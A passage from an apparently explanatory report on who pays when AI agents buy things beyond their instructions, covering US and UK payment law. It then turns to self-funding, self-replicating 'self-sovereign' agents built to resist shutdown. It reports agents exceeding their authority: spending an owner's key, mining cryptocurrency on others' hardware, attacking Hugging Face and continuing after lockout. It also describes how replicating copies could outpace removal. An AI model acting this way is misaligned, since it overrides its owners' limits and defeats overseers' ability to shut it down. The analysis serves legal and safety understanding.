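These rules favour the seller. The owner could argue that the agent exceeded its instructions, but that argument can fail even with a human agent if the owner's conduct led the seller to believe the agent had authority. Giving an agent a working login and a card might lead the seller to believe this.

UETA lets an individual cancel a mistaken transaction only if they made the mistake while dealing with the other party's electronic agent and had no opportunity to correct it. This would cover a customer who typed 100 instead of 10 on a site with no confirmation page. A mistake by the customer's own agent doesn't clearly qualify.

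The official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's definition of "electronic agent" allow for the possibility that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and leave courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. No court appears to have decided whether an owner must pay for something that a language-model agent bought outside its instructions.

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The use must be by another person without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder must receive no benefit from it. An owner who used the goods an agent bought would have difficulty meeting the last condition. Software is not a "person" under the Act, so a bank could also argue that the owner had used the card through a tool.

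The closest court decisions involve people. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate, told him to charge no more than $500, and asked American Express not to let the account exceed $1,000. The charges came to about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held that the use was not unauthorised. If courts treat AI agents the same way, a spending limit in the agent's prompt will not free the owner from paying the card issuer for charges above that limit.

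Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and transfers from consumer bank accounts. Its definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. According to the official commentary, a consumer who authorises somebody to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds that authority. A consumer whose agent misuses an account should therefore notify the bank immediately, although this protects only against later transfers.

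It is unclear how Regulation E applies to an agent. If the agent is the owner's tool, the owner arguably made the transfer. If the company running the agent counts as the person who made it, the outcome may depend on whether logging in to a shop with a saved card counts as furnishing access. Fowler logged in to let Operator check prices, not to let it pay. No court appears to have decided either point.

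Businesses have less protection. Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a business must generally honour a transfer if its bank checked it in good faith using a commercially reasonable security procedure that they had agreed on. An agent with the company's credentials would probably pass that check.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment from a bank account is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The bank's record that somebody used the card or login doesn't necessarily prove consent. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, although the customer may have to cover up to £35. A customer who deliberately or with gross negligence failed to keep their security details safe can lose the whole amount.

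A UK owner can therefore start by arguing that they never consented to the payment, which is a stronger position than that of a US debit-card customer who gave the agent access. But the bank could argue that the owner consented by setting up the agent, or was grossly negligent in sharing a password with it. UK courts don't appear to have settled this question either.

### Agents without an owner

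The response procedure relies on someone who can revoke the agent's credentials and answer for its purchases. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider what an agent would need to keep running without such a person. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without needing continued human participation.

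Such an agent would have to work without supervision, obtain and spend its own resources, move or copy itself so that no single party could easily shut it down, and adapt as conditions changed. Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way there. A level 1 agent depends on a person for accounts, computing power and money. At level 2 it can pay for itself, which requires

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

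where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making transactions and recovering from failures.

Two figures from the paper give a rough idea of how close agents are to covering their own running costs. One agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and the developer MiniMax reports running costs of about $1 an hour for one of its models in certain configurations. Running that model for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. But the figures come from different systems, the earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post, and one good week is weak evidence of what an agent would earn later.

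A level 2 agent still depends on a particular host, which can shut it down however much money it has. A level 3 agent starts new copies of itself faster than others can remove them. If hosting companies remove five copies a day and the surviving copies start four, the group eventually disappears. A level 4 agent can also change its methods and code when a company blocks it or it loses a source of income.

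None of the documented cases goes beyond level 1. The DN42 agent rented servers with its owner's key. The PyPI agent searched for money and found none. ROME came closer to earning something when it mined cryptocurrency, but it used Alibaba's processors, and there is no evidence that it paid for its own upkeep. AISI's agents left accounts for later agents to use, so some of their work carried over, but the later agents existed only because AISI kept starting runs.

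The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were more persistent. According to ITWeb, they continued on OpenAI's infrastructure after Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and OpenAI began shutting them down on 19 July. ITWeb also notes that they earned no money, held no funds and bought no computing power. They used only machines that somebody else was paying for.

ITWeb describes the remaining work towards self-sovereign agents as "procurement, not research", because anyone can already buy a wallet, a payment service and computing power for an agent. Qu and colleagues, whose work ITWeb relies on, are more cautious. They expect such agents in the near term but describe unsolved technical problems, such as errors that build up over long tasks and self-modifications that break something that used to work. They cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only about 2.5% of realistic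 freelance projects. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent that has to cover its own costs needs a steady income as well as a wallet.

Some existing projects have a few of these features. For instance, the chatbot Truth Terminal manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues consider such systems fragile because most rely on a single source of income, typically a novelty cryptocurrency.

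Whoever launched a self-funding, self-copying agent might be traceable, so ITWeb may overstate the case when it argues that such an agent would leave no operator to punish. Qu and colleagues would place some legal responsibility on anyone who materially enables or benefits from such an agent's deployment, and would provide a way to freeze or seize its funds. They warn that treating the agent as a full legal person could let its developers avoid blame.

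If such an agent registered a domain in an invented person's name, the registrar could suspend the domain for false contact details. But an agent with its own money and several running copies could try another registrar.
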